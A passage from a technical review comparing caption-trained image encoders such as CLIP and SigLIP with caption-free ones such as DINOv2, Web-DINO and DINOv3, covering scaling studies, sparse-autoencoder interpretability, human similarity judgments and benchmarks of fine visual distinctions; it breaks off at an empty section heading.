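
Santurkar and colleagues used BLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well a caption matches its image, to measure how descriptive captions are. COCO's captions scored highest and YFCC's lowest. One image-caption pair from COCO was worth about two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. Replacing the Flickr titles of 100,000 YFCC images with captions written by BLIP raised CLIP's accuracy from 34.7% to 54.8%, and ten BLIP captions per image raised it to 59.1%. The images were the same, so the original titles had been limiting accuracy. However, BLIP had already learned from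 many other image-caption pairs, so its captions also added knowledge from that training.

Consistent wording helped too. Santurkar and colleagues generated artificial captions from COCO's object labels. CLIP scored 57.5% when trained on one human-written caption per image, and 59.2% when trained on artificial captions that mentioned every labelled object and always used the same word for it. Leaving out objects at random lowered the score to 57.7%, and varying the words as well lowered it to 56.6%.

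These results complicate the argument from captions, which relies on which words people choose and what they mention. With one caption per image, CLIP did better when trained on a complete list of objects from a fixed vocabulary than on human sentences. Human captions did better, by about two points, only when CLIP had five per image. They therefore contain useful information beyond the list of objects, but CLIP needs several captions per image to learn it.

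In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of text by training CLIP on about 450,000 ImageNet photographs with different combinations of their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. They also trained it with template sentences that contained little more than the category name. Combining more kinds of text raised the accuracy of text queries on ImageNet and made accuracy depend less on how common a category was in the training images. The sparsest Flickr text did about as well as the templates. "Descriptive" here means that there was more text, whereas Santurkar and colleagues used it for text that matched the picture, which a long Flickr description may not do.

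Wen and colleagues also found that CLIP, even with template sentences, favoured common categories less than an ordinary classifier did, an advantage that has little to do with language. The advantage seems to arise because each batch contains only some of the categories, about 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 in a batch of 1,024, so an image of a rare category competes with fewer common ones. When they trained the ordinary classifier on a random subset of categories at each step, it became about as robust as CLIP with templates.

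A similar change helped DINO, which sorts images into a large set of learned prototypes. With its standard recipe, DINO averaged 60.8% on 12 datasets after training on ImageNet but 56.7% after training on web images. Using a random subset of the prototypes at each step raised the web-image average to 60.0%. Liu and colleagues trained DINO on web images, so part of its deficit may come from a training recipe poorly suited to such images.

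CLIP still depended on what captions mention even when trained on large amounts of data. Wen and colleagues examined CLIP models trained on at least 400 million image-text pairs and compared accuracy on each category with how often captions mentioned it. The two were weakly related on most datasets, but more strongly related for bird and flower species. This fits the narrower reading of Liu and colleagues' probe results, that CLIP learns a species partly because people name it.

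### Two billion images without captions

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison at a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP models on 2 billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP, an open recreation of CLIP's training data. They trained DINO models, which they call Web-DINO, on the same images without the captions. The encoders had 1 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and each processed 2 billion images during training.

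Fan and colleagues attached each frozen encoder to the same language model, Llama-3 8B, and tested the resulting VLMs on 16 sets of questions about images. The table gives the average scores over all the questions and over the four sets about text and charts.

| Encoder size (parameters) | All questions: Web-DINO | All questions: CLIP | Text and charts: Web-DINO | Text and charts: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
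| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

CLIP hardly improved with size, while Web-DINO improved at every step and overtook it at 5 billion parameters. On questions that depend mainly on careful looking, such as counting objects or judging depth, the largest Web-DINO led by about 61 to 55, but it was still behind on text and charts. When it was trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, its score on text and charts rose from 31.4 to 39.4, and Fan and colleagues report that it had caught up with CLIP.

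These results contradict the claim that no number of images can make up for missing captions, at least for large encoders. A large encoder and varied training data both seem necessary to do this. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on ImageNet alone, its average score stayed at about 46 as the model grew from 1 to 5 billion parameters. SimCLR may have levelled off in the earlier experiment because its network was small.

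The choice of training images also mattered a great deal. Fan and colleagues kept only the images with charts, tables or documents (about 26 million, or 1.3% of the collection) and trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on them for the same total of 2 billion images, counting repeats. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, higher than the 36.1 scored by a CLIP of the same size trained on the full collection. Web-DINO's score on general questions fell by only 2.1 points.

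Web-DINO trained without captions, but language still influenced the choice of its training images. A small VLM selected them by answering a question about each one, and MetaCLIP's collectors had already used captions to balance the collection across concepts.

More training also made patch features less useful to agents. As training went from 2 to 8 billion images, the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO improved slightly on ImageNet, from 86.0% to 86.5%. On ADE20K, which requires a category for every pixel, its score fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and its errors in estimating depth grew. *DINOv3* reports the same deterioration of patch features during long runs with large networks, and adds a further training stage, called Gram anchoring, to counteract it.

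An encoder trained without captions can't answer text queries by itself, because no text encoder shares its embedding space. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) froze DINOv2 and trained a text encoder to match it. Together, the two encoders classified images from text queries at least as well as CLIP-like models do, though SigLIP remained better at matching individual images with their captions. DINOv2's features must have separated most of the categories before any text was involved.

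### From ten million images to billions

Liu and colleagues cite the size of their training set as a limitation and point to Fan and colleagues' work as the larger test. The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Liu's encoders were far smaller than any of Fan's, and CLIP is ahead at the small end of Fan's range, especially at reading text. The gap in reading text closes with scale.

Fan and colleagues did not test cars and birds, so it is harder to say whether the gap closes there too. *DINOv3* offers the best substitute. It reports linear probes for many released encoders, though their training data differ. On iNaturalist 2018, a test with thousands of plant and animal species, the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO scored 65.3% and SigLIP 2 scored 80.7%. So billions of web images without captions did not make up for the missing species names. But DINOv3, also trained without captions,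 scored 85.6%. Averaged over 12 smaller datasets, including the same cars, birds and flowers, Web-DINO scored 90.2%, DINOv3 93.0% and SigLIP 2 93.7%.

The result was similar for drawings. The researchers trained probes on ImageNet photographs and tested them on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same categories. Web-DINO and DINOv3, which were trained without captions, scored 75.6% and 91.1%. SigLIP 2, which was trained with captions, scored 92.2%. An encoder trained without captions can therefore recognise things across styles almost as well as one trained with them.

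DINOv3 differs from Web-DINO in both its training recipe and its images, so these scores don't show which caused the gap. DINOv3 was trained on automatically selected images mixed with ImageNet, which might have helped it on tests built on ImageNet's categories.

DINOv3 may also have learned some language from the images. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed about 1,500 words on 96 background photographs. From the embedding of each image, they subtracted the embedding of a matching image with scrambled lettering. They averaged the differences for each word over the backgrounds and used these averages to find the words most similar to it. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 55% in a much smaller CLIP. In DINOv2 and the 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO,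 no country name did.

In one of the two DINOv3 models, the embedding of a printed word was also close to photographs of the thing it names. For more than half of 200 names, the right category ranked first out of 1,000. Gjølbye and colleagues can't say where this association comes from. DINOv3's training images are mostly public Instagram posts, and the model may have learned the association from writing in the pictures, which is still there when captions are removed from training.

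Agents often need small encoders, because a robot has to process several camera images every second. DINOv3's developers trained smaller versions to imitate the largest one, and report that the Large version comes close to it on many tasks. But only the biggest of the smaller versions kept the links between printed words largely intact. In that version, Gjølbye and colleagues found the capital among the ten nearest words for 60% of countries, as in the original. They found it for only 12% in the Large version and for none in the Base version. The Base version is a network of the same class as Liu's encoders and the CLIP model that reached 55%.

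## Inspection of trained models: neurons, sparse features and human similarity judgments

The controlled experiments compared encoders by their scores, which are little help in understanding how an encoder reaches its answers. An encoder might recognise crashes in photographs and cartoons through one feature that covers both, or through several features that each cover a few cases. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained encoders to see which images each part responds to. CLIP has a real counterpart to the car crash example.

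### Neurons that respond to a person or an idea

A neuron in a network outputs one number, called its activation, for each input. To work out what a neuron detects, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most and look for what the images have in common.

In 2005, neuroscientists described a cell in a human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, spiders, and pictures of the written word "spider". For comparison, the paper shows a person-detecting neuron from an older image classifier, which responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

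Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of a CLIP model's ResNet image encoder. They could interpret 38. Another 9 responded to several unrelated things, and they could make no sense of the other 3.

Goh and colleagues studied one neuron more closely by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Donald Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to his associates, such as Mike Pence. They think of these neurons as the visual version of topics in text. A topic is looser than a category and may not be the grouping an agent needs. For example, a robot should not treat a spider and a man in a Spider-Man costume alike just because they share the word "spider".

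Other neurons respond to art styles, which fits the theory's prediction that captions can lead a model to learn a feature for drawing style as well as one for crashes.

Because the same neurons respond to things and to their written names, text in an image can mislead the model. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. OpenAI made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating a "finance" neuron, which also responds to the string "$$$". An agent that relied on these features could mistake a box's label for its contents.

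OpenAI's researchers also looked for a "San Francisco" neuron in CLIP but could not find one, even though the model can often recognise that a photograph comes from the city and sometimes name the neighbourhood. They believe the information is somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction that involves many neurons rather than a single one.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, extended this work to vision transformers. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise one feature's activation, summed over all patches. They then compared the result with the ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. One feature deep in a CLIP model, which they labelled "music", produced an image resembling a disco ball, and its photographs showed boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer. Another, which they labelled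 "morbidity", produced skulls and tombstones, and its photographs included zombies and bloody weapons.

Ghiasi and colleagues report that transformers trained as classifiers had features for single objects or common backgrounds, but none for conceptual groups like these. The comparison is narrow, because a network trained only to separate 1,000 categories gains little from grouping a boombox with a record player, and it is usually trained on far fewer images than CLIP. They also did not examine a self-supervised encoder, so their result cannot separate the effect of captions from the effect of varied web images.

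### How a sparse autoencoder works

Searching single neurons will miss any concept that the network spreads over many of them. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, and a common explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. On this account, each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and each neuron contributes to several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to recover those directions.

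Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one on CLIP and another on DINOv2. They ran each encoder on ImageNet and saved 100 million patch vectors of 768 numbers from layer 11 of 12. Write x for one such vector. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list f of 24,576 features and then tries to rebuild x from f:

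$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W and the offsets b are what training adjusts. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

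The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second charges a price λ for every unit of activation, which drives most features to zero.

Suppose there is a single feature and x has a component a along its direction. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.1, a component of 0.30 gives an activation of 0.25, and a component of 0.04 gives none. The penalty therefore removes weak components and slightly shrinks strong ones. Training also rescales every column of W_dec to length one after each step, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. Many later studies use a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations.

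This procedure produces features without names. To find out what they detect, Stevens and colleagues select patches in a picture, sum each feature's activations over those patches, and look up the images that most strongly activate each of the features with the highest totals. A person then decides what each feature's images have in common.

They test the name by changing the feature. They compute f, change one entry, rebuild the vector, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct the first time. The reconstruction error cancels out, so if feature i has direction d_i, the whole operation reduces to

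$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

An intervention moves the patch vector along one direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researcher then passes the changed vector to the classifier and checks whether the output changes as expected from the direction's name.

### The "crash" and "Brazil" features

Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to car accidents, crashed planes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal in general. The closest match they found in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to all of those pictures, and the ImageNet photographs that activated it most did not show crashes. DINOv2 had features for particular visual aspects, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but the researchers found none that covered crashes across styles.

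The result was similar for countries. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. Other CLIP features responded to German symbols but not the Belgian flag, and to a portrait of George Washington but not one of Louis XIV.

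The interventions worked on other features. With a linear classifier for bird species on top of CLIP, Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, and the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "yellow feathers" in a picture of a tropical kingbird changed the prediction to gray kingbird, which has a gray chest. On DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. A patch-level classifier then labeled the sand "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the other patches hardly changed.

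These tests are stronger evidence than a gallery of images, because the feature's name predicted which wrong answer the classifier would give. But Stevens and colleagues show selected examples and give no success rate. They also did not suppress the crash feature or the Brazil feature, so it is unknown whether anything downstream depends on those two. The DINOv2 examples included features for beds, toilets, paintings and cars, and when they suppressed the car feature, a van disappeared from the predictions too. DINOv2 evidently has features for kinds of things, even though it was trained without captions.

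The crash and Brazil examples do not support a conclusion as strong as the one Stevens and colleagues draw from them, that purely visual training cannot produce the abstractions CLIP gets from captions.

The researchers started from features they had noticed in CLIP and looked for matches in DINOv2. If they had started from DINOv2's most striking features, CLIP might have been the model without a match. They also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features and judging which settings gave good ones. This is a reasonable way to get readable features, but the researchers' expectations could influence the choice.

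The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained two autoencoders on each of six encoders, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as stable if the second autoencoder contained one with a cosine similarity above 0.5. By that measure, 50.1% of CLIP's features and 83.7% of DINOv2's were stable. A second run on CLIP might therefore not produce the crash feature. DINOv2's higher stability makes it less likely that a second run would find a crash feature the first one missed. Colin and colleagues used a smaller, TopK autoencoder on the last layer, so their percentages may not apply here.

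Even a thorough search that finds no crash feature would not show that DINOv2 lacks the information, as the San Francisco case illustrates. A fairer test would be to train a linear probe on each encoder to recognise crashes in photographs, then try it on cartoons. In that kind of test on ImageNet's categories, DINOv3 scored only about a point below SigLIP 2. Crashes and countries are looser ideas than ImageNet categories, so captions may matter more for them. But the largest DINOv3 models also learned to place printed country names near their capitals without captions.

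In the one case researchers examined, CLIP had a single direction for crashes in several styles and DINOv2 apparently did not. A small policy can use a single direction more easily than information spread over many, so this difference could matter to an agent even if both encoders contain the same information.

It is easier to test whether other systems use such directions. *LLaVA*, the open VLM from the matched training experiments, reads its images through CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes inserting a sparse autoencoder between CLIP and LLaVA's language model. When the researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a short love poem and raised a "pencil" feature, the poem became one about pencils. They repeated the test with 1,000 features, this time asking for one word that described the blank image, and measured the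 similarity between that word and the feature's top images in CLIP's embedding space. Raising the feature increased the similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. On the same measure, correct pairs of images and category names average 0.283 and random pairs 0.185. The language model therefore responds to individual CLIP features, at least when they are raised far enough.

### Features across several encoders

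Later studies looked at more features and searched in both directions. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) learns one shared set of features for several encoders, so no encoder has to be chosen as the starting point. Some of these features respond in only one encoder. Those specific to DINOv2 concern depth, perspective and geometry, such as corners, the top face of a box or the brim of a dome. Those specific to SigLIP often combine a thing with its written form, such as musical instruments and printed notes. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that captions help an encoder read text. It also suggests that an encoder trained only on images has distinct features that might be more useful for controlling a gripper than a "Brazil" feature.

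In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), researchers labelled images by simple properties such as colour warmth and roughness of texture, and counted how many of each image's nearest neighbours shared a given property with it. In early layers, more than 48% of neighbours did in every model. DINOv2 stayed sensitive to these properties into its late layers, while a standard vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt became less so. For one image, DINOv2's late-layer neighbours all had outdoor backgrounds, mostly green grass of similar texture. The standard transformer's neighbours had more varied background colours, and ConvNeXt's varied even more, with logs and wooden floorboards among them. This fits the pairs Liu and colleagues found, in which DINO matched images by colour and style. But neither of the less sensitive networks was trained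 on captions, as CLIP was, so captions cannot be the only way to make an encoder less sensitive to colour and texture.

The largest hand count, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), found less difference between encoders. It labelled about 6,600 sparse features, 200 per layer, from a vision transformer trained on labels, from CLIP and from DINOv2. The categories included line, colour, texture, object and "semantic", which meant a consistent high-level idea even if no single word describes it. In all three encoders, low-level features dominated the early layers, while objects and high-level ideas dominated the later ones, and the paper describes the patterns as similar. If captions were the main source of semantic features, CLIP should stand out in such a count. But the count can't show whether one "object" feature covers cartoons as well as photographs,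 because the images came from ImageNet.

Automatic scores could replace this labelling. The best known is the monosemanticity score, which measures how consistently a feature responds to one thing. For each pair of images, it weights the similarity of their embeddings by how strongly both images activate the feature. A feature scores high if the images that activate it resemble each other. In the study of LLaVA, 71 people saw pairs of image sets and chose the set that looked more focused on the same thing. Their choices agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were nearly equal and 93.5% when they were far apart.

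The score depends on an encoder to measure similarity, however, and the choice of encoder can decide the outcome. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features from VideoMAE, a video encoder, scored about 0.97 when VideoMAE itself supplied the similarities, while features from DINOv2 scored between 0.32 and 0.37 when DINOv2 supplied them. When CLIP supplied the similarities for both, every score was between 0.67 and 0.68. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) explains that some encoders give all images embeddings that point in roughly the same direction, so any two images seem similar and every feature scores well.

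The "Brazil" feature would probably get a low score from any judge that groups images by appearance, because a flag, a city skyline and a pavement pattern look nothing alike. The study of LLaVA used DINOv2 as its main judge. Researchers can use such scores to compare autoencoders trained on the same encoder, but not to determine which encoder has more abstract features.

### Comparisons with people

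Colin and colleagues used human judgments instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they picked the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps showing where it responded. In one task, participants clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, scored so that 50 was chance level. In another, they described the feature in a sentence, and the researchers measured how similar participants' descriptions were. The analysis covers 377 participants and about 13,400 responses.

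| Encoder | Trained on | Click score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| Supervised ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

People understood the features of the label-trained networks best. Among the four newer encoders, CLIP was level with DINOv3 and SigLIP with DINOv2, although only CLIP and SigLIP were trained with captions. If captions gave an encoder human concepts, people should have understood the features of those two best. The set-up may favour label-trained networks, because all the features came from sorting ImageNet photographs into ImageNet categories, which is close to what such networks learn to do. That would not explain why captions made no visible difference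 among the other four.

The strongest predictor of how well people understood a feature was how small an area of the image it responded to. Colin and colleagues point out that DINOv3's training explicitly promotes such local features. People can more easily name a feature that responds to a dog's ear than one that responds faintly to half the scene. The measure therefore reflects where a feature responds as much as what it means, and it could underrate a broad idea like "Brazil".

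The study is also relevant to features that researchers name by hand, because people can be confident in a wrong name. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features (3.68 out of 5), although those features came last on both measures in the table.

Encoders can also be compared with people on similarity judgments. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one that belongs least. The remaining two count as the more similar pair, and many such choices show which objects people group together. An encoder can take the same test by finding the two embeddings with the highest cosine similarity and rejecting the third. Given a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass, most people would presumably keep the two animals together. If an encoder's most similar pair is the buffalo and the grass, at 0.6 compared with 0.4 for the buffalo and the spider, it rejects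 the spider, perhaps because buffalo usually stand on grass.

Colin and colleagues measured how well their six encoders matched human similarity judgments from THINGS and two other datasets. Encoders generally agreed with people less on broad comparisons, such as between a buffalo and a spider, than on fine ones, such as which of two butterfly species looks more like a third. Encoders that matched people better on the broad comparisons in THINGS also had features that people understood better, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for the click score. The correlation was 0.71 on a second dataset of broad comparisons, which was not statistically significant with six encoders. Agreement on fine comparisons did not predict how well people understood the features.

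This comparison can't show whether captions bring an encoder closer to human groupings, because the six encoders learned from different images. Answering that would take odd-one-out tests on encoders trained on the same images, such as the CLIP and DINO that Liu and colleagues trained on the same 10 million pictures. The theory doesn't clearly predict the answer either. Training on captions rewards an encoder for placing a buffalo near a spider only to the extent that the same captions suit both. People who photograph them tend to write "buffalo" and "spider", and seldom "animal", so captions may leave out the broad categories that everyone takes for granted.

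Researchers can also train encoders on human similarity judgments, and Colin and colleagues consider odd-one-out choices a promising signal for this. In the earlier work they review, such training helped encoders transfer to some new tasks, such as finding similar images, but sometimes hurt classification. They credit Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) with showing that matching people's broad groupings affects later tasks differently from matching their fine ones. An encoder that places all animals together might help an agent measure novelty, but the same broad grouping might hurt an agent that has to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

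## Tests of fine visual distinctions

A robot that recognises a drawer may need more information to use it, including whether the drawer is open or closed, its position and orientation, the number of drawers, and the location of small parts such as the handle. Other tasks depend on subtype, such as the model of a car. Researchers test these distinctions by keeping the object's name fixed, or nearly so, and varying one other property.

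Subtypes are easiest to recognise when people name them in captions. *From Glance to Focus* (2026) collects scores in which CLIP ViT-B/16 named the right car model for 63.9% of pictures and SigLIP for 90.6%. Aircraft models were much harder (23.8% for CLIP and 37.1% for SigLIP), and bird species fell in between (55.0% and 68.0%). LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, beat both encoders on aircraft with 50.6% but named the right species for only 19.1% of the birds.

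### Image pairs that CLIP rates nearly identical

The best-known test of the other distinctions, described in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), began with a search for CLIP's mistakes. The researchers embedded images from two large collections with both CLIP and DINOv2, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. If DINOv2, which was trained only on images, separates two pictures that CLIP barely distinguishes, CLIP has probably encoded at least one of them badly.

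The MMVP benchmark consists of 150 of these pairs, with one simple question per image, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The open VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, scored below 25%. GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, but GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people.

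GPT-4 then sorted the questions into nine kinds: orientation, presence of a specific feature, state, count, position, colour, physical structure, written text and viewpoint. The researchers used these to make a second test, MMVP-VLM, for encoders alone. It has 15 pairs of each kind, and the encoder must match two captions to two images. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 19.3%, SigLIP 37.8%, and the best model, DFN, 39.3%. A CLIP-type model with 5 billion parameters reached only 33.3%. Larger networks and more data helped with colour and state but barely with the other seven kinds. No model scored above 26.7% on orientation.

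CLIP scores below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because an encoder that barely separates two images tends to match both captions to the same image, which always fails.

MMVP favours DINOv2 by design, since the researchers chose pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP ViT-L/14 does not. They did not look for the opposite pattern, but Liu and colleagues searched in both directions and found pairs that only DINO placed close together. MMVP therefore shows where CLIP is weak but can't be used to rank the two kinds of encoder.

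CLIP could still tell apart two images whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.95 if the caption's embedding pointed along the difference between the two image embeddings. Vectors of length one at that similarity are √0.1, or about 0.32, apart, so a caption could score up to 0.32 higher with one image than with the other. At CLIP's lowest temperature, a gap of 0.05 is decisive.

Encoders have improved slowly on this test. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) still lists SigLIP at 39.3%. VLMs have improved faster, although the newest results come from a different test. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. They counted a question as solved if any of a model's three attempts was right. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6%, compared with 37.2%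 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine differences, 60.0% about states and attributes, 56.5% about relative orientation, and 27.5% about counting. When shown a picture of a fox that faces the viewer but looks left, it answered three times that the fox was looking at the viewer.

These percentages don't estimate everyday error rates, because the researchers removed the easy questions but allowed three attempts. The states-and-attributes category seems to have about 15 questions, since every model's score on it is a multiple of one fifteenth. A wrong answer may come from the language model's reasoning, so the benchmark can't show what the image encoder missed.

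### Open or closed, whole or cut

*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (2024) reports a test that scores object recognition and state recognition separately. For a picture of a whole apple, the model chooses among "whole apple", "an apple that is cut", "an apple that is peeled" and similar phrases. Any answer that mentions an apple counts towards object accuracy, but only an answer with the right state counts towards state accuracy. Object accuracy was generally high, and state accuracy was about 30% lower.

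A model can get a single question about a fine visual distinction right by luck, so *STATUS Bench* (Inoue, 2025) combines three tasks on handmade image pairs: identifying the state in a picture, finding the picture that fits a description, and identifying what changed between the two pictures. The strongest VLMs of 2025 still struggled with subtle differences when they had to get all three right.

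Robots have nevertheless read states from CLIP successfully. *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task of Pre-Trained Vision-Language Model* (2024) compares the camera image with many sentences and searches for the weighting of their similarities that best separates two states. With this method, a robot could recognise whether a transparent door was open, whether a tap was running, and whether a kitchen was clean, without retraining any network. A weighted sum of sentence similarities is the same as the similarity to one combined vector, so the method amounts to a linear probe built only from sentence embeddings. Its success suggests that an embedding can contain a state even when a single sentence is a poor way to read it.

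### Missing information or a poor query

To separate these two explanations, Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited seven frozen encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families in *Seeing Is Not Addressing*. They rendered 23,040 images that combine 8 shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, such as striped, cracked or speckled. Each combination appears in 24 versions that vary in pose, viewpoint, lighting, background and material.

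The test used two queries for each value, such as "striped". The text query averaged the embeddings of three phrases, such as "a striped surface", and the image query averaged the embeddings of example images that show stripes. The test then assigned each new image, rendered in settings absent from the examples, to the value with the most similar query. If only the image query works, the embedding contains the distinction but the text query doesn't capture it.

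| Property | Guessing | Image query | Text query | Text query after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern (10 values) | 10.0% | 90.7% | 59.8% | 89.6% |
| Hue (12 values) | 8.3% | 83.5% | 59.9% | 81.3% |
| Shape (8 values) | 12.5% | 81.5% | 67.8% | 77.9% |

The image query did better for all three properties, by about 14 to 31 points on average across the encoders.

The last column comes from a small repair. For a value v, take the image query for v and subtract the average of the image queries for the other values. Let d be this difference, scaled to length one, and let q be the text query. The corrected query is

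$$q' = \frac{q + \alpha d}{\lVert q + \alpha d \rVert}$$

where α is a strength that the researchers chose on separate images. Suppose q · d is −0.1, so the word "speckled" scores speckled examples slightly below the average of the other patterns. Any α above 0.1 reverses the order.

The correction helped in all 21 combinations of encoder and property. Jeon and colleagues also measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a query ranks the right images ahead of the others. The mean over all properties rose from 0.616 to 0.817. "Speckled" rose from 0.08 to 0.55, while "checkered" was already at 0.98. Only "teal" got worse, falling from 0.61 to 0.59.

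Several controls support their explanation. Using the direction for the wrong value made retrieval much worse. Moving the text query towards the example images, without subtracting the alternatives, raised the mean only to 0.674. On one SigLIP 2 model, changing the phrasing moved the pattern score between 0.50 and 0.63, but after correction every phrasing reached about 0.87 or 0.88. Adding synonyms lowered the score. When the researchers faded the patterns out of the images, both the original and the corrected queries did worse, but the corrected ones kept a lead of about 0.24 even at a tenth of the patterns' original strength, and lost it only once the patterns were gone.

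A general adjustment of the text embeddings fixed only part of the problem. Jeon and colleagues trained one linear map per property, which raised the mean to 0.716. Adding the correction for each value raised it to 0.806. On real photographs, the correction raised average precision from 0.526 to 0.760 for textures, from 0.581 to 0.762 for clothing patterns and from 0.624 to 0.860 for materials. Garment length remained difficult, with average precision rising from 0.262 to 0.369.

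The size of the gap depends on the measure. For patterns on the same SigLIP 2 model, the image query assigned 91.9% of images correctly and the text query 67.6%, but their average precision was almost equal (0.649 and 0.635). An average of striped images can therefore work well for distinguishing stripes from other patterns within one picture but be little better than words for finding all the striped pictures in a collection. The direction that contrasts stripes with the alternatives worked well for both tasks.

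The correction also uses labelled images, so it is closer to training a small classifier than to improving the wording of a description. Some of the gap may come from word meanings, because the renderer's "mottled" may not match what caption writers call mottled. The audit also didn't include state, position, count or orientation, so it is unclear whether the words or the embeddings cause errors on the distinctions that robots often need most.

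### Objects away from the centre

Information can also disappear when the encoder combines its patches into one embedding. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 photographs of an object placed on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The model chose among four captions, which named the object, the furniture, both, or something else. The caption naming both was always correct. An object on the table is usually near the middle of the picture, while one beside it is not.

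All 17 models did worse when the object was off-centre. CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 94.2% to 76.7%, and SigLIP from 97.1% to 69.6%. Several models fell well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they consistently ranked an incomplete caption such as "a chair" first.

Distance from the centre explains only a small part of these drops. Chew and colleagues also pasted small pictures of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, either in the middle or at the edge. Four CLIP models averaged 25.5% in the middle and 22.1% at the edge. The photographs also differ in other ways, including the object's size and surroundings.

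Chew and colleagues traced the loss to the class token, which supplies CLIP's pooled embedding. In their examples, the class token attended mostly to the middle of the image, while patch tokens still attended to objects near the edge. When they stopped the class token from attending to itself and spread that attention over the patches, accuracy on off-centre objects rose by 8.9 points on average in four models, but the gap between centred and off-centre objects was still 32 points. Drawing red boxes around objects that a separate detector found helped by 7.7 points on average but hurt some models.

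### Similarity for one chosen attribute

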